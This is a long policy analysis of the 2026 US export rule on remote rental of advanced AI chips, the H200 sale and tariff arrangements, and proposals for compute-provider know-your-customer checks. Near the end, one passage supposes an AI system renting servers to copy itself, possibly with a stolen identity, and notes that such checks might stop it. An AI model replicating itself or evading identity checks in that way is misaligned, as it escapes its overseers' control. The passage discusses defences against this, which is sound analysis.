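The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual attribution as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

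### What triggers the licence

The licence requirement tied to rental is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24, and covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that these items are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable. BIS will decide applications case by case, and exporters cannot use the usual licence exceptions unless BIS allows it, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

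BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware. Lawyers writing a separate commentary in the National Law Review (2026) made their own estimates:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

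These are small installations by industry standards. Four racks of B300s, at 150 kilowatts each, would draw 0.6 megawatts, whereas BIS had told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer could have imported more than twice as much computing power each year, 26.9 million TPP, without a licence.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long the customer rents. A Chinese company could stay just below it by renting 757 H100s and run them all year. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported for training Llama 3 405B.

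### Three rentals under two tests

BIS applies a second test, which it says has always been part of its 2023 rule. That rule requires a licence for chips "for" a restricted-country company. According to BIS, this includes chips in a data center where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. The table applies both tests to data centers that use B300s.

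| Chips rented to one Chinese company | Aggregate TPP | Over 12 million? | Share of the data center | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 21.6 million | Yes | 40% | No |
| 200 of 300 | 10.8 million | No | 67% | Yes |
| 223 of 170,000 | 12.04 million | Yes | 0.13% | No |

All three rentals require a licence if BIS's reading of the 2023 rule is right. Otherwise, renting the 200 chips in the small data center would not require one.

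Because the threshold is a fixed number rather than a percentage, a single customer renting four racks could push the 170,000-chip campus over it. The licence duty applies to chips going to a data center that is over the threshold. Read literally, it would then cover every new chip for the campus, including those for tenants with no link to China. The operator might well turn the four-rack customer away.

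The new threshold is less restrictive for small data centers, but the 50% test has no stated minimum size. A Chinese start-up that rented 50 of a provider's 80 B300s would use only 2.7 million TPP and still be the main user.

Two Chinese companies might together avoid both tests. If each rented 90 chips in a 300-chip data center, they would use a combined 9.7 million TPP, and neither would be the main user. The limit Nvidia has reportedly imposed on its cloud customers is stricter in this case, because it counts all Chinese business together, which here comes to 60%.

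Legal summaries differ on whether the 12 million TPP applies to each restricted-country customer or to all of them combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to access for "a" company. Most other firms refer to companies in the plural, and WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that such companies receive at a site. A provider with ten Chinese customers renting 30 B300s each, or 16.2 million TPP in total, would be wise to assume that BIS will combine their rentals.

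However, BIS does not add up what one customer rents from unconnected providers. A Chinese developer could rent 200 B300s from each of five companies, for a total of 54 million TPP, without exceeding the threshold at any of them, provided that each company had at least 400 chips. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to use all 1,000 chips for one training run, but the chips would work well for separate experiments or for serving finished models.

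### Linked sites and customers behind customers

A provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several of its own buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, even if the link is purely digital. If a provider rented a Chinese company 60 B300s at each of four linked sites, each site would account for only 3.2 million TPP, but together they would reach 13.0 million.

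This definition could cover much of an ordinary cloud, since clouds are built to move work between sites. Morrison Foerster advises providers to check whether BIS would count their sites together, and to consider keeping the machines that serve restricted-country customers separate. Separating them would at least let a provider show which chips those customers could use.

BIS also counts computing power that reaches a restricted-country company through someone else, such as a reseller that rents chips and sublets them, or a customer that uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Suppose a Japanese start-up rents 300 B300s in Osaka to build a model for a Chinese retailer. The 16.2 million TPP are still "for" the retailer, even though it never logs in to a server.

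According to Holland & Knight, the rule's preamble extends this to customers that provide models to a company from a restricted country. That could include a British developer that rents 5,000 chips and sells one office in Shanghai access to its chatbot. BIS seems unlikely to want licences for every such case, but the published summaries mention no minimum amount of Chinese business.

BIS relies on the chip seller to find out who these customers are. An exporter that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must collect information about the data center's know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the center's customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before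 shipping.

BIS says it looks at ownership to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A check of headquarters alone would have identified Megaspeed as Singaporean, even though it began as a spin-off from a Chinese company's overseas business.

The meaning of "ultimate parent" is also unclear. Section 744.24 applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, but the ownership checks must also cover control. Holland & Knight think BIS may be reading the term broadly enough to include a company that controls another without owning it. A Singapore start-up with a Chinese founder and American investors could be hard to classify.

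The presumption of knowledge makes it riskier for a chip maker to avoid learning customers' names. Nvidia can work out its share in a revenue-sharing deal from revenue totals alone, but it now has a legal reason to ask the cloud company who is renting. Fleet Intelligence cannot supply those names, and a cloud company that refuses to supply them may not get its chips.

### What happens to chips already in place

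The rule also applies when a cloud company that bought its chips for local customers later takes on a large Chinese tenant. BIS now treats that change of use as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence even though the chips don't move. Whoever owns or operates the chips must get the licence, even if they had no part in importing them.

Suppose a Japanese provider rents 100 B300s, with a combined 5.4 million TPP, to one Chinese company, and a second Chinese company asks for 150. If BIS adds the two together, the total is 13.5 million TPP, and the provider needs a licence before accepting the second customer. An exporter that ships chips without a licence must warn the buyer about this requirement in advance.

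BIS has also closed off an exemption that foreign resellers might have used. Under the EAR's *de minimis* rules, a foreign-made product can fall outside US control if controlled American components make up only a small part of its value. A server maker cannot rely on this exemption if it knows that the chips in its product will go to a prohibited use.

Data centers that were already serving restricted-country companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An application still pending on that date would not be enough. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

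The 90-day provision is one of the least clear parts of the rule. It applies to data centers that provide a "significant" volume of computing power, but BIS does not define "significant". A&O Shearman thinks that anything above 12 million TPP probably counts. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that these licenses would lift. The stated penalty for continuing without a license is "future export restrictions", which may worry providers less if they need no more American chips.

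If a Chinese tenant uses more than half of a data center, BIS's position is that the original shipment already needed a licence, and it tells companies in violation to disclose this voluntarily. A provider that applied for permission to continue would have to describe the arrangement to the agency that could penalise the provider for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

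### Recommendation systems and data centers in the United States

A data center does not need a licence under section 744.24 for computing power that restricted-country companies use only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool that exclusively ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content to users. The definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

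ByteDance is an obvious candidate for this exception, since TikTok depends on recommending videos. But under the word "exclusively", ByteDance would lose the exception for the whole cluster if it rented 5,000 chips for recommendations and trained a chatbot on them at night. The provider might not notice, because methods for recognising training have not been designed to tell a recommendation model from a chatbot. It would probably have to rely on the customer's word or demand access to the customer's software.

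A larger omission is data centers inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip sent from a factory to a data center in Texas for use there has not been exported from the United States, and BIS's instructions on customer checks refer only to a "foreign data center". The lawyers in the National Law Review conclude that the rule does not cover computing power rented from American data centers.

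A Chinese company might therefore rent 10,000 chips in Texas without a licence under the new section, while renting 223 B300s in Tokyo would require one. The Tokyo rental would require a licence even if an American company ran the site, because BIS made no exception for foreign data centers with US operators.

The rule leaves out American data centers because BIS chose to regulate rental through the export of chips. If the purpose is to limit what Chinese companies can compute, this is a serious gap. A Chinese customer gets the same computing power from chips in the United States as from chips abroad, and can take home a model it trains on either. BIS has also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights. Chips in the United States are still less of a worry in other ways, because nobody can divert them to China without first exporting them, and American courts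 have power over the provider.

### The five-country licence and a campus like Firmus's

Under the second licence duty, exporters need permission to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

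BIS will consider US national security and foreign policy when it reviews an application, along with the strength of the country's own export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A careful cloud company in Malaysia could have a weaker application because of things that only the Malaysian government can change.

No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Instead, the supplier must report each month on the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, and the model, TPP and quantity of the chips. BIS has lacked a regular record of which American companies are installing chips in Southeast Asia and how many, and these reports would provide one. But they cover shipments, and the supplier does not have to list everyone who later rents the chips.

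Firmus's planned campus in Batam, Indonesia, would have to satisfy both parts of the rule. Unless Firmus qualifies for the exclusion through a US headquarters or parent, its suppliers need a licence for all of its advanced chips, up to 170,000, even if every tenant is Australian. If restricted-country companies rent more than 12 million TPP, section 744.24 applies as well. They would pass that threshold by renting 223 B300s, or about one in every 760 chips if the campus had all 170,000.

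An American cloud company building nearby could receive its chips without the destination licence, although it would still have to stay under the limit for Chinese customers or get a licence to exceed it. That is a considerable advantage when customers want capacity quickly. A neocloud that has promised capacity by a certain date may now have to tell its lenders that the date depends on BIS licensing.

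The exclusion is harder to apply when different companies own, operate and use the chips. Legal summaries describe it as covering an "ultimate consignee or end user" based in the United States. An American developer that rented the whole Batam campus might argue that it is the end user, since BIS calls a main tenant a "remote end user" when the tenant is Chinese. An American finance company that leased chips to Firmus might claim the exclusion as the chips' owner. BIS may reject both arguments, because accepting either would let a local operator receive chips without the check that the licence is meant to provide.

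Leases also become riskier in these five countries, because passing a failed lessee's chips to another user now needs a licence unless the exclusion applies. Fewer companies can therefore take over the chips quickly. Lenders may assume a lower resale value as a result, which would raise the cost of leasing.

The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. A licence is required there too, except for transactions between companies that BIS has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight.

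### Did BIS already have this power?

The strongest of the three claims in the legal dispute is that BIS can require a licence to export a chip because of how a data center will use it. Congress gave the government power over exports of goods, and BIS has long based licences on intended use.

BIS's authority to require a licence is less certain when a foreign data center rents out chips it already has. BIS has to argue that a new tenant changes the use of the chips and that this change is a transfer. Critics can reply that nothing is transferred and that the data center is only selling a service, which BIS placed outside the EAR in its 2009 advice. WilmerHale calls the rule a significant exception to that advice and questions whether the 2018 export-control statute supports the whole rule.

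BIS's claim about the past is the weakest of the three. BIS says in the preamble that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that Chinese companies receive or use as ordinary end users. If so, a cloud company that bought chips mainly to serve a Chinese tenant was breaking the rule even if its lawyers thought the deal was legal. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review describe this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deals "contestable".

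Evidence from the time mostly supports the critics. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a lawyers' summary from the month BIS issued the rule, explained the similar phrase "to or for" as a way to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, and did not mention tenants. BIS's guidance of May 2025 is also hard to reconcile with the new reading, because it made the licence depend on knowledge of a military-intelligence or weapons use. If the 2023 rule already required a licence whenever a Chinese company was the provider's main customer, that condition would have been unnecessary in those cases.

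BIS can answer that "for" is a broad word, that it never promised to read it narrowly, and that guidance on military uses did not cancel other licence requirements. These are fair points about what the text can mean, but they are less persuasive as grounds for punishing a company that followed the common interpretation. American courts generally expect an agency to give fair notice of what it forbids before it imposes a penalty.

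The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument for the future by letting the government control remote use directly. BIS would no longer need to establish that an export or transfer had taken place. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, which Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, called an overwhelming majority. The bill could also provide a basis for restricting rentals from data centers in the United States.

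The bill had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale published its analysis. If it does not pass both houses before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. This is awkward for BIS but does not settle whether it already had them. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, since a clear statute is easier to defend. A court would look mainly at the 2018 statute and could reach its own view.

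A court may not do so for some time. The 2018 statute exempts most export-control decisions from the procedure that companies normally use to challenge a federal regulation. A company might therefore have to break the rule and then dispute the penalty. Few would take that risk when BIS can restrict their supply of chips in the meantime, so the rule could change the market even if a court would strike down parts of it.

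### Objections to the rule's design

The law firm WilmerHale calls the 12 million threshold notably low, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites among the main subjects for industry comments. Renting 223 B300s, enough to reach the threshold, costs about $7.8 million a year at $4 an hour per chip. A Chinese airline could spend that much on customer-service software without training an advanced model, and the United States would then be examining an ordinary business contract under a control aimed at military and strategic risks.

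A higher limit would make it easier to assemble large amounts of computing power from several providers. At 120 million TPP, a Chinese developer could rent 2,222 B300s from each of five unconnected companies, or more than 11,000 in all. Supporters can also point out that crossing the threshold leads to a review, not an automatic refusal. Katten makes a similar point about allied countries, where data centers can still buy American chips. How much this reassures the airline depends on how quickly BIS decides, and the rule is too new for anyone to know that.

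Providers also object to collecting so much information about their customers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that many existing contracts do not entitle providers to ask who owns a customer, who its own customers are or what it does with the chips. A neocloud may be especially reluctant to give such details to Nvidia, which invests in some of its rivals and takes a share of revenue from others, because a list of large customers and their needs would be commercially valuable.

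BIS has a good reason to insist on the checks, because a rule about who rents chips cannot work if the seller never asks who the renters are. The privacy problem is easier to reduce. The seller must obtain enough information about the data center's checks, but this need not include every customer's name and contract. An independent auditor could examine the customer list and certify the total TPP going to restricted-country companies. BIS has not said whether it would accept this, but it could decide when it revises the rule after the comment period.

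The speed of the change has also drawn complaints, because providers had to comply before they could comment. Some have three- to five-year rental contracts, and a provider that cuts off a Chinese tenant may be sued for damages if the contract does not allow for new export rules. The case for moving quickly is that a long warning would have let companies ship more chips and sign more leases before the deadline. The 90-day period is a compromise, but it leaves providers little time to identify every customer's owners, apply to BIS and receive an answer.

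## Should restricted buyers be rented chips, sold them for a government share, or refused both?

In 2026, Chinese companies had two main lawful ways to get large amounts of American computing power, and BIS had a separate licensing policy for each. Its November rule covered renting chips in other countries, and a January rule covered buying Nvidia's H200 for use in China. Some American analysts would rather rent chips to Chinese companies than sell them, the Trump administration has allowed sales in exchange for a share of the revenue, and many in Congress want to allow neither.

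| Policy | What the Chinese company gets | What the United States can still undo | What outsiders can observe | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | Computing time, and any model it trains | The unused time | Who rents, how many chips and for how long | The compute provider, which has already paid the chip maker |
| Selling for a government share | The chips, for as long as they work | Future shipments, support and updates | Mostly what the buyer chooses to report | The chip maker and the US Treasury |
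| Refusing both | Nothing by lawful means | The refusal itself, by granting licences later | Very little | Chinese chip makers and smugglers |

### The case for renting

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) says, "When the United States sells chips, they're gone forever." A cloud provider that rents them out can check its customers for links to the Chinese military and cut them off if circumstances change. RAND adds that renting earns money twice, first when the chip maker sells to an American cloud company and again when that company charges rent. Each renewal also gives the United States a chance to bargain.

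A commentary in Just Security also argues for renting, because selling chips probably wouldn't keep China dependent on American technology. Huawei is working on ways to run CUDA programs on chips not made by Nvidia. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that a chip sold in China can pass to another user, who may hide behind a shell company.

The advantages of renting depend on who runs the data center. RAND has American companies such as Amazon and Microsoft in mind, but most of the large rentals that reporters have uncovered were from Asian providers, which keep the rent and the customer records. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent outside the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. If so, the United States learns less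 from the rentals that Chinese companies prefer.

Long contracts also weaken RAND's point about renewals. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, whereas RAND says companies replace chips every three to four years. A tenant could therefore go longer between negotiations than a company that buys its chips. The US government could press the provider to break the contract early, but Tan warns that it "can pull this lever only once". A general cut-off would give Beijing a strong reason to build its own supply, and the threat would be much weaker once that supply existed.

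### What the tenant keeps

In February 2026, four advocates of tighter controls wrote to Senate leaders to support the Remote Access Security Act. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris McGuire, Brendan Steinhauser and Peter Wildeford argued that "physical possession of advanced chips is no longer required to leverage their capabilities" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They said Chinese developers can train models on rented American hardware, and that China uses such models for its military, mass surveillance and intelligence work.

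A tenant keeps any model it has already copied, even after the rental ends. Customer checks may not help much either. The letter cites a CSET study of thousands of AI contracts with the Chinese military, which found that almost three quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. Many of them might have passed a check for military links before they won their first contract. But the study does not show that any of them used rented American chips.

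This is a better argument for refusing both than for selling. A company that buys chips also keeps the models it trains and can go on to train more. It can use its chips where a network connection would be too slow or unreliable. Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples of work that still requires physical access to chips.

### Ten thousand chips, sold or rented

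Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 H200s to a Chinese company and the chips last five years. The sale transfers 50,000 chip-years, where a chip-year is one chip available for one year. A provider that rents the company the same number of chips for one year transfers 10,000 chip-years.

| Time since the start | Sale: chip-years used | Sale: chip-years left, which the seller cannot stop | Rental: chip-years used | Rental: chip-years the provider can still stop |
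|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Six months | 5,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| One year | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0, as the contract is over |

After the year is up, the provider still has the chips and can rent the remaining 40,000 chip-years to someone else.

Much of the gap comes from comparing a chip's five-year life with a one-year rental contract. A five-year rental would also commit 50,000 chip-years, but after one year the provider could still withhold 40,000 of them, while the seller could withhold none.

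Chip-years do not measure what the tenant has already made. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H200s perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. In less than four months, they could match the computation that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. Ending a one-year rental after six months would prevent half of the planned use, but the tenant could already have a finished model trained with that much computation.

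### The 15% arrangement

In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of the H20 and the MI308, two chips designed for the Chinese market, in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump had first demanded 20% but lowered the figure after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as Bauerle Danzman recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026).

*U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) contrasts the Nvidia and AMD deal with the policy of the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, which both argued for barring more and more sensitive products from export to China. According to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025), experts in security, economics and law reacted to the deal with disbelief.

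The arrangement had little time to work. Nvidia told investors later that month that the US government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, and Beijing was already discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Even if all of those sales had been to China, the government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

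### The 25% tariff and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. Tang and Tran describe the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's push for its own chips while withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

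The government collects its 25% as an import tariff, since the rule that BIS published in January 2026 does not mention a payment. BIS requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from every shipment in the United States before export, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first. They would presumably incur the tariff on arrival, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

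For case-by-case review, an application also has to meet these conditions:

- **Performance.** The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- **American supply.** Sales to China must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- **Quantity.** The total TPP shipped to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers for the same product since its launch.
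- **Users.** The chips must not be for military use. The exporter must list any planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and describe how the buyer will keep prohibited users out.
- **Models.** If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its tenants may pass on model weights trained on them to anyone whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give military users remote access to such models.

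The last condition goes further than most chip controls because it still applies to the model after training. It would be hard to enforce, and Tang and Tran doubt that American officials can audit these promises inside China.

BIS still refuses by default when a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data center outside China. Alibaba could therefore get case-by-case review for 10,000 chips in Shanghai, but BIS would by default refuse it the same chips in Singapore, where US officials could probably inspect them more easily.

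In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue that the rules should keep America ahead in total computing power, rather than keep China's chips a generation behind. The 50% limit is a step in that direction, but it applies to each product separately, so a Chinese company could buy H200s under one limit and AMD's MI325X under another.

### Few chips reached the mainland

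Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s. In February, David Peters, a Commerce Department official, told a House committee that as far as he knew, the department had approved no sales (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*). Nvidia said on 25 February that it had a licence to export a small number but had earned nothing from it (Bloomberg, *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*).

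By mid-May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any, according to Reuters' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed Beijing, saying it wanted to keep investment in its domestic industry.

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the summer, Tom's Hardware reported in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. China's main planning agency was approving every purchase individually, and most of the chips each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland.

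In the next quarter, the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200. On 17 November, Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping them to China but gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Even at $25,000 each, those chips would cost $15 billion, more than six times the revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other periods, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

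If the tariff applied to the full sale price, $2.4 billion of chips would have brought the Treasury $600 million. The government collects the tariff when chips enter the United States, so it could keep the money even if Beijing never let them into China.

### Can the government charge for an export licence?

The 15% arrangement faced two legal objections. The 2018 export-control statute bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

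The Supreme Court has enforced the constitutional ban on export taxes strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than the services the exporter used. A 15% share of revenue has the same problem, because it also depends on the value of the sale.

In August 2025, the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the arrangement's legality. Defenders could argue that the payment was part of a bargain and not a tax because Nvidia and AMD agreed to it, but this argument is weak if the companies could get their licences only by agreeing. A better answer to the constitutional objection is that a chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China has not been exported from an American state, though the statute's ban on fees would still apply.

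The 25% tariff avoids much of this difficulty, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports and BIS does not make payment a condition of the licence. But BIS requires the test that brings the chips into the United States, a detour that Tang and Tran describe as a way to make the tariff apply. A court that treated the test and the tariff as a single scheme might still consider them a charge for permission to export.

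It is not clear who would bring the case. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious candidates, but both need further licences from the government they would be suing.

A payment on every sale also gives the government a financial reason to approve exports that it should judge on security grounds, much as a share of cloud revenue gives Nvidia a reason to keep a customer it has doubts about. The sums so far are too small to matter much to the Treasury, but a president can use them to present a security decision as a good deal.

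Under current law, the Commerce Department can allow or block advanced chip exports without asking Congress. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks want to change this with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. The Standard reports that the bill could make it harder for future administrations to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales. The bill had support from both parties in early December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), but it had not become law.

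### Refusing both, and the shortage of chips in China

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, wants to deny China both advanced chips and remote access to them. At Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's hearing on 3 December, he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and he called remote use by Chinese developers unacceptable (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* argues that requiring civilian use cannot make sales safe, because the same AI that manages a company's supply chain can coordinate military logistics.

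Refusal would hurt China most while its own factories cannot meet demand, and there is good evidence of a shortage. A Tencent cloud executive quoted in the February letter to the Senate named limited computing resources as the company's most severe problem in developing AI. According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but was allocated 16,000. He put Huawei's total capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips and expected the shortage to last around three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, so these figures are uncertain.

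Rental could make up much of the shortfall. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calculates that access to 670,000 H100 equivalents would increase China's advanced computing power by about 60%. Known rental deals total at most about 360,000, which would add up to about 30% at the same ratio. Refusing rental could therefore slow Chinese developers considerably.

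The main objection to refusal is that it helps Huawei. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips will push China to develop its own more effectively. Ozimek's *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony* (2026) reports that Huang made a similar case to House lawmakers and warned that Huawei could then spread Chinese technology around the world. In October 2025, he said that Nvidia's share of China's market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

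Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a "sliding scale" that the Trump administration drew from this argument. The United States would permit sales of better chips as Huawei's chips improved, so that Huawei never had the market to itself.

The evidence from 2026 gives this reply limited support. If Liang's figures are right, Huawei already had more demand than it could meet, so extra customers could not have increased its output that year. Over a longer period, they could help Huawei by paying for new factories and giving programmers a reason to adapt their software. But Beijing was already creating this demand itself by barring state-funded data centers from using foreign AI chips and, Tang and Tran report, by making some imports conditional on buying Chinese chips as well.

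Beijing let in some H200s. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies increasingly run finished models on domestic chips but still train them on Nvidia's. The H200s therefore supplied what China lacked most, chips for training, which supports refusing both sales and rentals in the short term.

Supporters of sales want China to stay dependent on American technology. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the participants asked how "addicted" China was willing to become and whether the United States could exploit that dependence later. Judging by Beijing's limits on the H200, China was not willing to become very dependent. The host, Jordan Schneider, raised a separate argument for sales, that China's reliance on chips made in Taiwan might reduce the risk of conflict over the island.

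Refusing both could also lead China to retaliate. After the United States extended export controls in 2025 to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronics. The two governments suspended these measures for a year, but Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, and it could restrict exports again.

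### When one route closes

If one way of getting chips is banned, Chinese companies can use another, as ByteDance and Alibaba did when they rented more chips abroad after the H20 restrictions of April 2025. Tang and Tran expect that if renting became harder, companies would try to buy more chips, and some would turn to smugglers. If H200s became plentiful in China, demand for rented chips could fall, because owners don't have to worry that a provider will cut them off.

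The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only one type of rental, infrastructure as a service. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns that a Chinese developer could avoid the bill by training on a managed platform, and wants it to cover those platforms too.

Tan says some analysts fear that the cost of American checks will push foreign data centers towards Chinese chips, although Chinese makers currently have few to export. That shortage makes refusal effective, and it also limits this risk for now.

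The November 2026 rule covers foreign data centers but not American ones, so it could encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States, as Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign rental would do. Their worries about American surveillance may deter them. If they came anyway, they would be renting from American providers whose machines and records were within reach of American law, which is close to the policy that RAND recommended.

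## Could AI safety rules be enforced through compute providers?

A safety rule might require an AI developer to test a large model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to protect the model's weights from theft. A government could enlist compute providers to enforce such a rule, much as BIS uses chip sellers to enforce export controls. Providers would report which customers had rented enough chips to build a leading model and cut off any that broke the rule, whether in California or Shanghai.

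In 2024 the United States proposed part of a system for enforcing AI safety rules through compute providers, but it does not appear to have completed it. The main American and European safety laws put their duties on developers instead. Enforcement through providers would also have limited reach, because roughly half of the computing power of the five largest American developers is used by those whose parent company runs most of the chips, so no outside provider could report on it.

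### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed adapting banks' identity checks for compute providers. A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, convert them into operations, and investigate any customer about to pass a threshold. They suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of computation used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training is commonly estimated to have taken 2 × 10^25 operations.

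A start-up that rented 20,000 H100s and ran them at 40% of their peak speed would reach that threshold in about 29 days. The provider would get a warning at 50% of the threshold, after two weeks, and another at 80%, after 23 days. If the provider had not verified the start-up's identity by day 29, it would have to end the service. Egan and Heim expect most checks to happen much earlier, because customers who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team.

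The start-up would have to name its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, and describe in general terms what it would use the chips for. The provider would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear. A government could later add safety conditions, such as proof that the developer follows certain security standards.

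The checks might also stop an AI system from renting computers to copy itself, since it would have to show that it was a real company or person. But a system using a stolen identity might still get through.

Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Some customers then split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice Congress later made a crime.

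AI developers could split their work between providers in the same way. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest. They would also need assurance that competition law allows them to exchange this information.

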